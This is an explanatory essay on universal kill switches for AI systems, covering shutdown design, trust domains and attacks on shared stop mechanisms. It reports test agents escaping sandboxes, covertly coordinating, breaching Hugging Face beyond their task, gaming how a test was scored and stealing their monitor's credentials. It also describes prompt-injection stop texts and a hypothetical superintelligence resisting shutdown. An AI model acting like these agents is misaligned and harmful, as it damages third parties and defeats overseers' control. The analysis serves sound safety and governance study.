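# Universal Kill Switches for AI Systems: The Security and Governance Risks of a Shared Shutdown Mechanism

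## What makes a kill switch universal

A kill switch is any mechanism for stopping a system quickly, outside its normal shutdown process. Factories, railways, lifts and fuel pumps all have them. Unlike an ordinary shutdown, which is orderly and avoids damaging the machine, an emergency stop puts speed first, and its designers accept damage to the machine if that prevents an injury. Interest in an equivalent for artificial intelligence revived in 2026, after what The Indian Express described as a string of hacking incidents involving AI agents (*What is a kill switch*, 2026). An agent is a language model inside a harness, a program that gives the model memory and tools and runs it in a loop, so that it can move money or run code as well as answer questions.

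A universal kill switch is a single mechanism or authority that can stop AI systems belonging to many organisations that do not otherwise trust or control each other. People also use the term for a rule that every developer must be able to stop its own system, but a country could adopt that rule without building a shared mechanism.

A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. A hospital runs a triage assistant that ranks arriving patients by urgency. A bank runs a payments agent that releases or holds transfers. A grid operator runs a scheduling agent that decides which power stations will run in the coming hours. All three build on one developer's model, which the developer runs in data centres rented from two separate cloud companies. Cloud A hosts the hospital's assistant, the bank's agent and the copy of the model that serves both. Cloud B hosts the grid operator's agent and a second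 copy of the model. The three agents therefore involve six organisations, none of which administers another's accounts.

### The six parts of a shutdown mechanism

A kill switch has more parts than the image of a red button suggests. To stop an agent and keep it stopped, people or automated systems must detect a problem, decide to act, issue an authorised command, send it over a channel to a component that can halt the work, confirm the halt, and settle how work restarts. The mechanism can fail at any of these six steps even if the other five work.

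In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central service for stopping model output on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the service tracks every job there that draws output from a model and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), each job registers and receives an identifier, which it attaches to every request it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. Before answering, the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring program marks its identifier as stopped, and the engine refuses the job's next request.

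No switch helps against an attack that nobody has noticed, and detection is weaker than the steps that follow it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports Anthropic's figures for the automated monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

Deciding to halt an activity also takes time. Under a rule OpenAI described earlier in 2026, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* makes clear that the 35 seconds begin only when the instruction reaches Control Room. If the half-hour rule still applies, human judgement may account for nearly all of the delay between alarm and halt. OpenAI wants to fully automate the most severe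 cases, but as of September the process still relied on people, according to The Next Web (2026).

An authorised command names a target and carries proof that the sender may stop it. The proof has a technical side, usually a cryptographic signature, and a legal side. The legal scholar Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and judged that roughly 80% had no usable stop. Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that in four out of five of those, the missing element was legal, not technical. The proportions depend on what Perez counted as usable, but the engineer with access to the off command may not be the official with the right to give it.

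Every designer of an emergency stop has to decide what happens when the channel fails and the signal is lost. A fail-closed system stops, and a fail-open system carries on. Engineers wire industrial stop buttons to fail closed, so that a broken wire halts the machine. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that Control Room does the same, denying every request if the service itself goes down. That suits a research cluster, where a false stop means a lost experiment. In the hospital, it would mean that a network fault left the casualty ward without its triage assistant. The channel also accounts for the 35 seconds. To cope with the volume of requests, Control Room keeps recent permissions in a temporary store, so an engine may briefly act on a permission that no longer holds.

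The component that stops an agent must lie outside it. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, learned this when her own agent began deleting her email. She typed two orders to stop, which had no effect, and hundreds of messages were gone by the time she reached her desktop computer and killed the process by hand (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026). Her orders were just more input that the model might or might not act on, while the operating system could end the process whatever the model's output. OpenAI put its stop in the inference engine for a related reason. Researchers own the code of their jobs and change it constantly, Raj notes, while every request must pass through one of the engine's few, uniform paths.

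Confirmation is easy to forget, because it's easy to assume that a command was carried out once it has been sent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee, would require a company to confirm that it had carried out a shutdown order and the government to verify it. A kill switch also needs a rule for restarting. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but only someone with a key can restart it, because a wrong stop usually does less harm than a wrong restart. That may not be true for a power grid.

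### What "stopping" an agent can mean

Five operations pass for shutdown, and they leave different things running. Take the bank's payments agent.

Stopping inference cuts off the model's output. The agent can't plan anything new, but its harness keeps running, and so does any transfer it has already submitted. Control Room works this way, so the research job's own code continues but receives no more output from the model.

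Revoking an AI model's credentials stops it from acting on anything outside itself, though it can still produce text. A credential is a key, token or certificate that a program uses to prove its identity and permissions. Once a credential is revoked, the services that rely on it refuse further requests. Kevin Bocek of the security company Venafi proposed stopping AI systems through their identities in ITPro's *AI needs 'kill switch' and open source influence to remain safe*, before the first international AI safety summit in 2023. Revocation can take effect late, because services keep accepting a credential until they learn that it has been revoked.

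Isolating the agent from the network blocks every route at once, including those that require no credential. The process keeps running, which preserves evidence, but it can still damage anything isolated with it.

Throttling slows the agent down or caps its use of computing power. A payments agent limited to ten transfers an hour can still make ten bad ones in that hour. But staff have more time to check each transfer, and customers keep some service.

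Cutting power stops every program on the machine, not just the targeted AI agent, with no chance to save work. This is trivial at a single site. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, but he thought a global shutdown almost impossible. The Indian Express points out that a large model runs in many data centres, which have backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage.

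### Trust domains

A universal kill switch has to work across a boundary, which computer security calls a trust domain boundary. SPIFFE, an open standard that programs use to prove their identity to one another, defines a trust domain as a namespace of identities backed by an issuing authority and a set of cryptographic keys. If the bank runs such a domain, its authority gives the payments agent a signed document containing the domain's name and the agent's name. Any service with the bank's public keys can check the signature. Organisations choose their own domain names, and SPIFFE has no central authority over the domains like the bodies that hand out internet addresses.

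Domains can federate by exchanging public keys so that each can recognise the other's programs, but this gives neither domain the right to command the other. CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes the project's focus as authentication alone (who is calling) and leaves authorisation (what the caller may do) outside its scope. The bank can therefore verify that an order to halt payments comes from the developer's server and still refuse it.

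The standard also contains what is in effect a kill switch. When a domain publishes an empty set of keys, every program that relies on those keys must treat all of the domain's credentials as invalid. The bank could use this to disable the identity of every program it owns without affecting the hospital's. How quickly this worked would depend on how often other services check for changes. SPIFFE recommends checking about every five minutes if a domain states no interval, but an example in the specification sets the interval at 28 days. A service on that schedule might accept a withdrawn key for up to that long.

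A SPIFFE trust domain can be smaller than a company, such as a department or a test environment kept apart from live systems. For shutdown, the useful boundary is control, so a trust domain here means a set of systems under one authority that governs their identities and permissions, such as one company's network. A universal switch is a shutdown mechanism or authority that stops systems in many trust domains with a single use. Its opposite is a scoped shutdown, which stops only a stated target, such as one session, agent, account or deployment. By these definitions, Control Room is central but not universal, because it reaches only OpenAI's own research systems.

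The blast radius of a control is everything that stops or breaks when someone uses or misuses it, or when it fails. A shutdown power is role-scoped if it reaches only what its holder's role makes them responsible for. For example, the bank's duty officer can halt the payments agent but has no command that affects triage.

### Four ways to be universal

A kill switch can work across trust domains because the systems share a command, a key, an authority or a supplier. People debating kill switches tend to treat these as the same, but a defence against the dangers of one may not protect against those of another.

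With a shared command, every system checks for the same signal. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested a version to Hall in which each data-centre chip would have to receive a message every minute to keep working. If the transmitter fails, or if all the receivers contain the same bug, AI systems at hospitals, banks and grid operators stop within the same minute, even though no one attacked them or decided to shut them down.

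Systems can share a command without sharing a key, because each can check the command against its own key. A signing key is a secret that its holder uses to mark messages; others can verify the mark but cannot produce it. If one key signs every stop command, a thief who copies it can halt all three agents, and no receiver can tell the thief from the rightful holder. The identity standard SPIFFE advises against a similar arrangement, using one root key in several domains, because a careless receiver may then accept an identity from any of them. It also forbids merging several domains' keys into one bundle, which would let one domain forge another's identities. Threshold authorisation, under which a command is valid only if at least *k* of *n* key holders approve it, makes theft harder but offers much less protection when the *k* holders sign a mistaken order in good faith.

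Under a shared authority, a minister, regulator or court can order all owners to stop their systems, and each owner then uses its own switch, so they need no common wire or key. This is slower, and some owners may refuse or misread the order. But the delay gives the grid operator time to hand scheduling back to its staff before it turns the agent off. The main risks are bad judgement and abuse of office, which better cryptography does not prevent.

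Nobody has to design a shared supplier, unlike the other forms. It arises whenever many organisations build on the same model or rent from the same cloud. On July 9, 2025, OpenAI's engineers deployed a faulty code change to part of its control plane, which sends commands to the systems that do the work. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* records degraded service for customers of one model for about 20 minutes and increased search errors for about 35. The failure was partial and brief, but it spread to unrelated customers through the same dependence that a deliberate stop would use. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security argues in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that smaller firms are the most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models.

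### Hard cases

Suppose the developer suspends the bank's account for breach of contract. This shutdown crosses a boundary because a decision in the developer's domain halts work in the bank's, but it is scoped because other customers are unaffected. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of Salesforce, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account, according to Axios. Whether a switch is scoped or universal depends on the largest target it accepts. If the developer's console also accepts "all accounts" as a target, the developer holds a universal switch, even if its staff have only ever used it on one customer at a time.

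A vendor that withdraws a model worldwide has used a universal kill switch. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both for all customers. The stop meets the definition even though Anthropic's other models kept working, because the definition depends on how many owners are affected. The case also combines two of the four forms, since an authority gave an order to one company and dependence on that shared supplier spread the effect to everyone else.

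A law that requires each developer to have its own switch does not create a universal one. Ten developers would have ten mechanisms with ten sets of keys, and a thief who stole one set could stop only one developer's models. Those models may serve thousands of customers, so the developer's switch can still be universal from the point of view of a customer such as a hospital, but the law did not create that dependence. Two additions to the law would make the switch universal. A standard interface through which a regulator could stop models directly would create a shared command, and a power to order every developer to stop at once would create a shared authority. The AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to be able to shut down their systems and includes a power to order shutdowns, but each order applies to the company whose system caused the incident.

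A data centre's power switch is universal under this definition, although most people would call cutting the power a local measure. If Cloud A cuts the power to its building, the hospital's assistant and the bank's agent stop, along with every other tenant's work, whether or not it involves AI. That one act stops the systems of many owners who had no say in it. It doesn't fully stop the model that prompted the cut, because a second copy keeps running on Cloud B, as does the grid operator's agent. The number of owners a switch affects is therefore separate from how completely it stops an AI system, and a switch can affect many owners while leaving copies of the system running.

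## The case for a switch that reaches across organisations

The hospital in the example above can turn off its own triage assistant, but it has no command that stops somebody else's agent from breaking into its records. Supporters of a universal switch start from that gap. Their argument has five premises:

1. An AI system can act on machines that its owner does not control.
2. The owner may be too slow to stop it, or unwilling, or unable.
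3. Separate owners cannot coordinate fast enough to stop it between them.
4. A wide stop would reach the system.
5. The harm averted would exceed the harm of stopping.

A critic can accept that the danger is real and that owners handle it badly, but still reject the switch because it would fail to stop the intended systems or because its drawbacks would be too great.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

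In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work and relied instead on isolating the agents in sandboxes, closed computing environments with no direct internet access.

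According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and that a flaw in that server let them reach the internet. OpenAI later brought in three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents using the server as a message board, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, though nobody had asked them to attack anything. OpenAI says they were looking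 for the answers, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. On the way, they took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored stolen material in a user's account at a firm that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Their path therefore crossed the systems of at least four owners, and only OpenAI could stop the agents. Modal's customer could shut down its application, Organization 1 could close the account, and Hugging Face could revoke credentials and rebuild machines. Each of these steps would have removed a route or a target but left the agents running.

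One well-documented case shows that an AI system can act on machines its owner does not control, but not how often this will happen. The conditions were also unusual, since the test rewarded breaking into systems and the usual safeguards were off. Still, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded more generally that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

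### How long the owner took

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. On May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' traffic had crashed the package server, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and let the cyber tests resume on July 7. At 00:06 on July 8 (all times are UTC), agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) judged that the company had missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of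 them could have triggered an earlier response.

The first secrets left Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on July 11. OpenAI began stopping the test runs eight and a half days later, at 17:37 on July 19. By then the attack was already over. Many of the agents' runs had stopped abruptly at the same time early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face had removed the intruder from its clusters.

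An attack on its own systems finally alerted OpenAI. On July 19, at 12:03, its monitoring tool reported odd activity around the package server, but staff didn't begin halting runs until more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents broke out of their container onto the machine running it and read 956 stored secrets, including the monitoring tool's credentials. OpenAI did not connect any of this with Hugging Face until the next day.

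Stopping every copy took longer still. OpenAI's staff reported that all work with the research model's family had been shut down by July 23, and two days later the company ended all training and inference on the model and its derivatives. On July 29 staff shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which was still running with little traffic. It took ten days from the alarm to shut down the last known copy, even though OpenAI controlled the research systems that ran the model, some of them in a public cloud, and had teams from across the company working on the problem. OpenAI was still developing tools to halt tests across the company when it published its report in August.

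So an owner can be slow to act, and for a while unable to, without being malicious. The June 27 call looks like a mistake of judgement rather than a refusal, and nothing in the case shows that an owner knew of the attack and declined to act. If an owner did that, a power to order that one company to stop, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, would be enough, and it would leave everyone else's systems running.

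OpenAI also argues that better alarms would have changed the outcome. Since the incident, it has expanded automated monitoring of its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight about its own product, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover its remedies. If the estimate is right, the incident supports putting a better alarm on OpenAI's own switch. A supporter of the universal switch can answer that this remedy protects the public only from owners who adopt it, and that OpenAI has far more money and staff for security than most companies that will run capable agents.

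### Coordination between owners

AI agents act faster than companies can consult one another. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of more than 160 an hour, day and night. An agent posted the first leaked production credentials on the message board 26 minutes after they leaked, and every other agent there could use them. Under OpenAI's half-hour rule, staff now have longer than that to judge a single alert.

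The companies needed days to work out which models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an attack by an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model. It thought the model might be a hosted one whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or an open-weight one. The attack actually came from a model that its own developer was testing, together with a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its data was safe. Each company held part of the evidence. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

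The two companies made the connection within a day of comparing notes. They were delayed because they didn't know they had anything to compare. A shared stop button would not have helped them find out, but a register of emergency contacts or a habit of sharing technical traces early might have.

The best reason to build a universal switch, rather than improve each organisation's own, is that a victim may be unable to identify the attacking model and so have nobody to ask for a scoped shutdown. If the attack is bad enough, the victim then needs a shutdown that covers every possible source, because nothing narrower is sure to stop it. This reason applies only while the source remains unknown.

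### The Kill ASI Switch

The most literal proposal for such a switch predates the incident. In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) sought a way to remove an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical system far more capable than humans, from every computing device in the world. They assume that an ASI could rewrite any software and steal any encryption key held in ordinary memory. A switch that was part of the ASI's own code or relied on the device's operating system would therefore be useless.

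They put the switch in separate hardware. Every device would carry a component on its data bus, the connection through which the processor exchanges data with storage and the network. The main processor could not alter this component's software. On receiving a "Kill-ASI" signal by radio or over the internet, the component would put the device into a safe mode in which the AI's code could not run. The device would also enter the safe mode if a regular "All-OK" message failed to arrive. The missing-message trigger is there so that killing or bribing the people who hold the switch would not disable it. In the terms used here, the system fails closed, on every device on Earth. (Other designs confine a similar check to AI chips.)

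Wittkotter and Yampolskiy treat the AI's memory as the main target, because a program stored on disk can restart after a power cut. They would return the device to its user, keep the AI from reinfecting it, and then delete the AI's data or make it inaccessible. They would also let cooperative AI systems keep backups in "shelters" under human control. The switch could target one AI system or all of them. Ideally nobody would ever use it, because its existence would deter AI systems from attacking.

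Under the proposal, every country would have to make the component mandatory in new devices, and the law would have to allow the destruction of devices without it in an emergency. Old computers, memory sticks and discs would have to be retrofitted or destroyed. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think a superintelligence most likely cannot be detected reliably on an unprepared device. They also expect it to resist, and suggest that the easiest way for it to do so would be to persuade people to give up the switch.

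They also require that no public service depend on a superintelligence, and that a basic version of each new service keep working without one. Their claim that a user would notice no difference when a device entered safe mode holds only under these conditions. The three agents in the running example depend directly on a general-purpose model. If a switch of this kind covered them, the hospital, the bank and the grid operator would notice a shutdown.

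Nobody has deployed anything like this. In a 2025 RAND study, Michael Vermeer, who called a global shutdown almost impossible in the interview cited earlier, examined blunter means governments might try against a rogue AI. They could detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would disable electronics; shut down the internet; or release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing resources. He found none of these options dependable and warned of severe collateral damage.

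Shutting down the internet to contain an AI model would be difficult, and would cause damage even if it succeeded. The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks with different owners, and no central control can turn them all off. A shutdown would leave the model running in any data centre that still had power. It would cut the model off from distant targets and from its other copies, but it would also cut engineers off from the machines they needed to inspect, and hospitals and banks off from services unrelated to AI.

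### What a wide stop would miss

No practical switch would cover every device, and open-weight models are the clearest gap. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Their requests then don't pass through a provider that could refuse them.

During the attack, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the intruder's logs with commercial hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender handling attack code from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own infrastructure and did in hours what would normally have taken days. A stop order to hosted providers would not have stopped that work, or an attacker running a model the same way.

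Stopping one copy of a model can leave others active, such as the second copy on Cloud B in the running example. OpenAI's late discovery of a running checkpoint shows that an owner can easily lose track of a copy even without theft. Tools that agents leave behind can also remain usable after the agents are stopped. On July 19 a different OpenAI model, in a separate test, found key material and forging code that the earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the first model would not have prevented this. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 repositories that had carried their messages.

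The harness creates a third gap, because its developer can give it a list of models to call. When one provider refuses a request, the harness tries the next. A bank might want this so that an outage at one supplier does not stop its payments, but it would also let an agent continue after a shutdown. The harness keeps the agent's memory, instructions and credentials, and the new model continues the task from where the old one stopped, though perhaps less ably.

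If an agent switches to a competitor when one provider stops it, a command that covers all the large providers at once will work better than a command that covers one. But the agent's harness can list an open-weight model on a local machine as its last fallback, which no agreement among providers would cover.

### The hosted-frontier reply

Supporters can concede all of this and argue that a switch needs to reach only the most capable AI systems, because those could do the most harm. The largest models need expensive computing clusters, and the few companies that host them can refuse requests. A switch that covered only hosted frontier models would leave a determined user with weaker ones.

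The July attack fits this reply fairly well. Both models behind it belonged to OpenAI, which attributes most of the activity to the more persistent one, a research model it never meant to release. The agents placed tools and data on outside machines but were driven by OpenAI's own tests. A switch on OpenAI's research cluster would have halted all the agents, but one fitted only to its paid services would have missed the attack.

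The reply also holds only if the open-weight models left running are too weak to matter. GLM-5.2 was good enough to decipher most of the agents' encrypted payloads. This shows that an open-weight model can do computer security work that is far from trivial, though it doesn't prove that GLM-5.2 could have carried out the attack. The switch becomes less useful as any gap between hosted and open models narrows, and a system at the frontier when a law passes may have an open equivalent before the switch is ready.

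If only a handful of companies host the systems that matter, only those companies have to talk to one another. They could keep separate switches and staff a common emergency line. Having so few hosts makes it more plausible that a wide stop would reach the systems that matter, but it also weakens supporters' claim that the owners cannot coordinate. The supporters' best answer is that even five companies may take too long when an attack passes stolen credentials from agent to agent in 26 minutes.

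### Comparing the harms

Suppose an alarm has probability *p* of signalling a real attack, and the attack would do harm *H* if nobody stopped it. A shutdown would prevent a fraction *r* of that harm, but would itself do harm *C*. On average, the shutdown does more good than harm if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. People who argue for a universal switch usually rely on this comparison and take *H* to be very large.

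But the alternative to a wide stop is usually a narrower stop rather than inaction. As an invented example, suppose an alarm has a one in ten chance of being genuine and the possible harm is 1,000 units. A wide stop would prevent 80% of that harm but cause 50 units of harm itself, for an expected net gain of 30. A stop at one company would prevent 60% and cause 5, for a net gain of 55, so it is the better choice. If nobody knows which company's model is responsible, and a stop at the likeliest one would prevent only 10% of the harm, its net gain falls to 5 and the wide stop is better. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the source can be identified.

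Stopping every model would have been the worse choice in the Hugging Face intrusion. The company found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI could have halted the agents on its own. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion by using language models to sort its security alerts, and it used them again to analyse what had happened. A switch that stopped every model would have disabled both uses in the middle of the attack.

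Supporters are thinking of a worse attack than this one. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, called the incident "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last. If the next attack threatened a very large number of lives, the disruption caused by a shutdown would matter less, and a wide stop would be justified if it prevented even slightly more of the harm than a narrow one. The case for a wide stop would then depend on whether it reached the system behind the attack. But the systems that could do that much harm are the most likely to have copied themselves elsewhere, or to have another model ready, before anyone pressed the switch.

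## How a shared shutdown mechanism can be attacked

Attackers may want either to trigger a shutdown mechanism or to stop it from working. An extortionist or a hostile state may want to trigger it in order to freeze a payments system or disable a hospital assistant. Someone running a malicious agent wants the switch to fail when its rightful holder uses it. The AI system itself can also be the second kind of attacker. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents read the credentials of the tool that was monitoring them.

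An attacker can cause an outage by forging the stop command, stealing the authority to send it, or raising a false alarm that leads the rightful holder to send it. They can then prolong the outage by interfering with the restart. An attacker can also keep an agent running by blocking the signal or tampering with the component that acts on it. Attackers gain more from each of these attacks when one switch can stop more systems.

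### Forging the command

If a receiver cannot check who sent a command, anyone who sends that command can trigger it. In August 2023, Poland's railways relied on such a system, called radio-stop, which uses a radio signal to trigger trains' emergency brakes. The signal was unencrypted and unauthenticated, and the instructions for producing it were public, as the security news site Niebezpiecznik pointed out in Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023).

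On the night of Friday, August 25, someone broadcast the signal in the north-west of the country and delayed more than 20 services. Railway staff also heard the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin over their radios. By the end of the weekend, false signals had stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). On Sunday, police in Białystok arrested two men, one of them a serving police officer, over three signals sent that morning. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reported that another 25 trains were stopped in four regions on the Tuesday after the arrests.

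Niebezpiecznik thought the incident was a prank and objected to the word "cyberattack", since the senders had not broken into anything. A deputy interior minister saw it as an attempt to destabilise the country before the October election. An unauthenticated signal makes such disputes hard to settle, because it carries no evidence of who sent it.

The network's operator, PKP PLK, defended the system in a statement carried in Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK*. Its president said that the radio-stop had prevented many dangerous events, that misuse was fairly common, and that false signals delayed passenger trains by under a minute to about 15 minutes. He said replacing the analogue radios with digital ones would cost about 200 million złoty, most of which the train companies would pay. PKP PLK had planned to make the change gradually and now promised to speed it up, but every company running trains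 on the network would have to change its radios too. The radio-stop is a shared command in the sense used earlier, and the owner of one set of receivers can't fix it alone.

A forged stop command to AI systems might do more harm than the Polish attacks did, because stopping a train is usually safe, while stopping a triage assistant leaves patients unranked. Radio also fades with distance, so an attacker has to be near the trains, but a command sent over the internet can come from anywhere. However, checking a signature in software costs far less than refitting a country's locomotives. Designers can largely prevent forgery by building in the check from the start, though off-switches built into chips would bring back the problem of replacing hardware.

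### A stop signal written as text

One experimental kill switch for AI agents has, by design, the same weakness as the radio-stop. When an agent browses the web, the text on a page can change what it does next. Criminals exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a page to divert an agent from its owner's task. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether a website's owner could use the same technique to halt a malicious agent without access to the model or the computers running it.

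Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 malicious requests covering eight kinds of harm, among them harvesting personal data, harassment and probing a site for vulnerabilities. Each request uses one of ten known patterns for getting past a model's refusals. The agents work on seven test websites in a closed environment, and the stop text always sits in the second page that an agent opens. Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of agent:

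- an ordinary one that reads text;
- one whose operator had told it in advance to ignore stop signals in web pages;
- one that could also see images;
- one built on an open model whose safety training somebody had stripped out.

They also compared four stop texts. The simplest was a handwritten command. The second was a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, and the third was a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised against a different model. The fourth, AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that leads a model to conclude its task is illegitimate.

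Some agents refused the request before they reached the second page, so the stop text did not cause their refusals. Lee and colleagues therefore calculate the halt rate only over the remaining runs. The rate is *a* / (1 − *b*), where *a* is the share of all runs in which the agent halts on first reading the text, before doing any harm, and *b* is the share in which it had already refused. If 20% of agents refused in advance and 40% halted at the text, the rate would be 50%.

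AutoGuard's halt rate reached 98.11% against image-reading agents built on the model Grok-4.3. Across all combinations of agent and model, it averaged 47.1%, compared with 46.3% for the handwritten command, 22.6% for the legal notice and 3.7% for the optimised string. The halt rate also varied widely by model, averaging 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4 across the four texts. When the operator expected such signals and had told the agent to ignore them, AutoGuard's rate fell to 16.4%.

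Even these figures overstate how well the text would work in real use. The test ensured that every agent that reached the second page saw the text, but a real agent might skip the page or cut the passage out. Lee and colleagues also ran each combination only once, and newer models may respond differently.

They then showed the same texts to GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 harmless tasks. The table compares the results with the share of malicious runs each text halted on the same model, this time without correcting for early refusals.

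| Text in the page | Malicious runs halted | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 78.66% |
| Handwritten command | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| Legal notice | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| Optimised string | 6.12% | 48.39% |

The handwritten command halted about half of the malicious runs and ruined nearly all of the legitimate work. AutoGuard did better, but it still reduced the harmless agents' successes by almost three quarters. Lee and colleagues conclude that this kind of text stops whatever agent reads it.

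They assume that the site's owner places the text. But an agent cannot reliably tell the owner's words from a visitor's, and much of what agents read comes from strangers. If the bank's payments agent reads invoices and the hospital's assistant reads referral letters, anyone who can send an invoice or a letter could try to stop them. Because both agents run on the same developer's model, wording that stopped one would have a good chance of stopping the other. Such wording would be a universal switch that nobody controls and that anyone who found or copied it could use.

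Developers also have good reason to fix the vulnerability that the switch relies on. A model that ignores instructions in web pages is harder for criminals to redirect, but it would also ignore a stop text. Lee and colleagues suggest putting stop texts only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads, so that agents can keep working elsewhere on the site. They regard even this as a stopgap until websites and agents have an authenticated channel, through which a site can state its limits and prove that they are its own. Authentication would keep out pranksters, but it would also create credentials that attackers would want to steal.

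### Stealing the authority to send it

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe began losing their internet connections. They belonged to KA-SAT, a broadband network of 110,000 to 120,000 modems owned by the American company Viasat. The evening before, an intruder had repeatedly tried to log in to the private connection that administrators used to reach the network's control servers in Italy, and eventually found a credential that worked. Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, gave this account at a conference in 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*.

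From there the intruder moved to the part of the network that manages the modems and simultaneously sent many of them what Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) calls "legitimate, targeted management commands". The modems carried out the commands because they were designed to trust that network. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Between 40,000 and 45,000 modems stopped working, many within about 45 minutes.

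How the intruder got the credential remains unclear. In its first report, Viasat blamed a misconfigured device guarding the administrators' connection. A year later, Colaluca said the company still could not explain the initial access, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. He ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and said the company had considered an insider. He also thought better basic security could probably have mitigated the less sophisticated part of the attack.

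The damage from the Viasat attack spread well beyond the likely target. The UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* blames Russia and names the Ukrainian military as the probable primary target. The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, and 5,800 wind turbines in Germany malfunctioned. Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service, because it sold through distributors who dealt with the customers. An AI developer whose model reaches hospitals through resellers could likewise not know what a shutdown would disable.

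The stolen credential gave the attacker broad access, but the network's partitioning contained the attack. It affected only the consumer broadband partition, which another company ran on Viasat's behalf. Government and mobile users whom Viasat managed directly on the same satellite kept their service.

Viasat's management network was not designed as a kill switch, and it could rewrite a modem's memory, which is far more power than stopping a modem requires. A stop credential for AI could be designed to do much less. If it can only make an inference engine refuse requests, someone who steals it can cause an outage but cannot alter the model or read anyone's data. The danger is that a developer will run the stop through its general control plane, which also delivers updates and changes permissions. An attacker who stole administrator access to that control plane could then do all of these things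 as well as stop the model.

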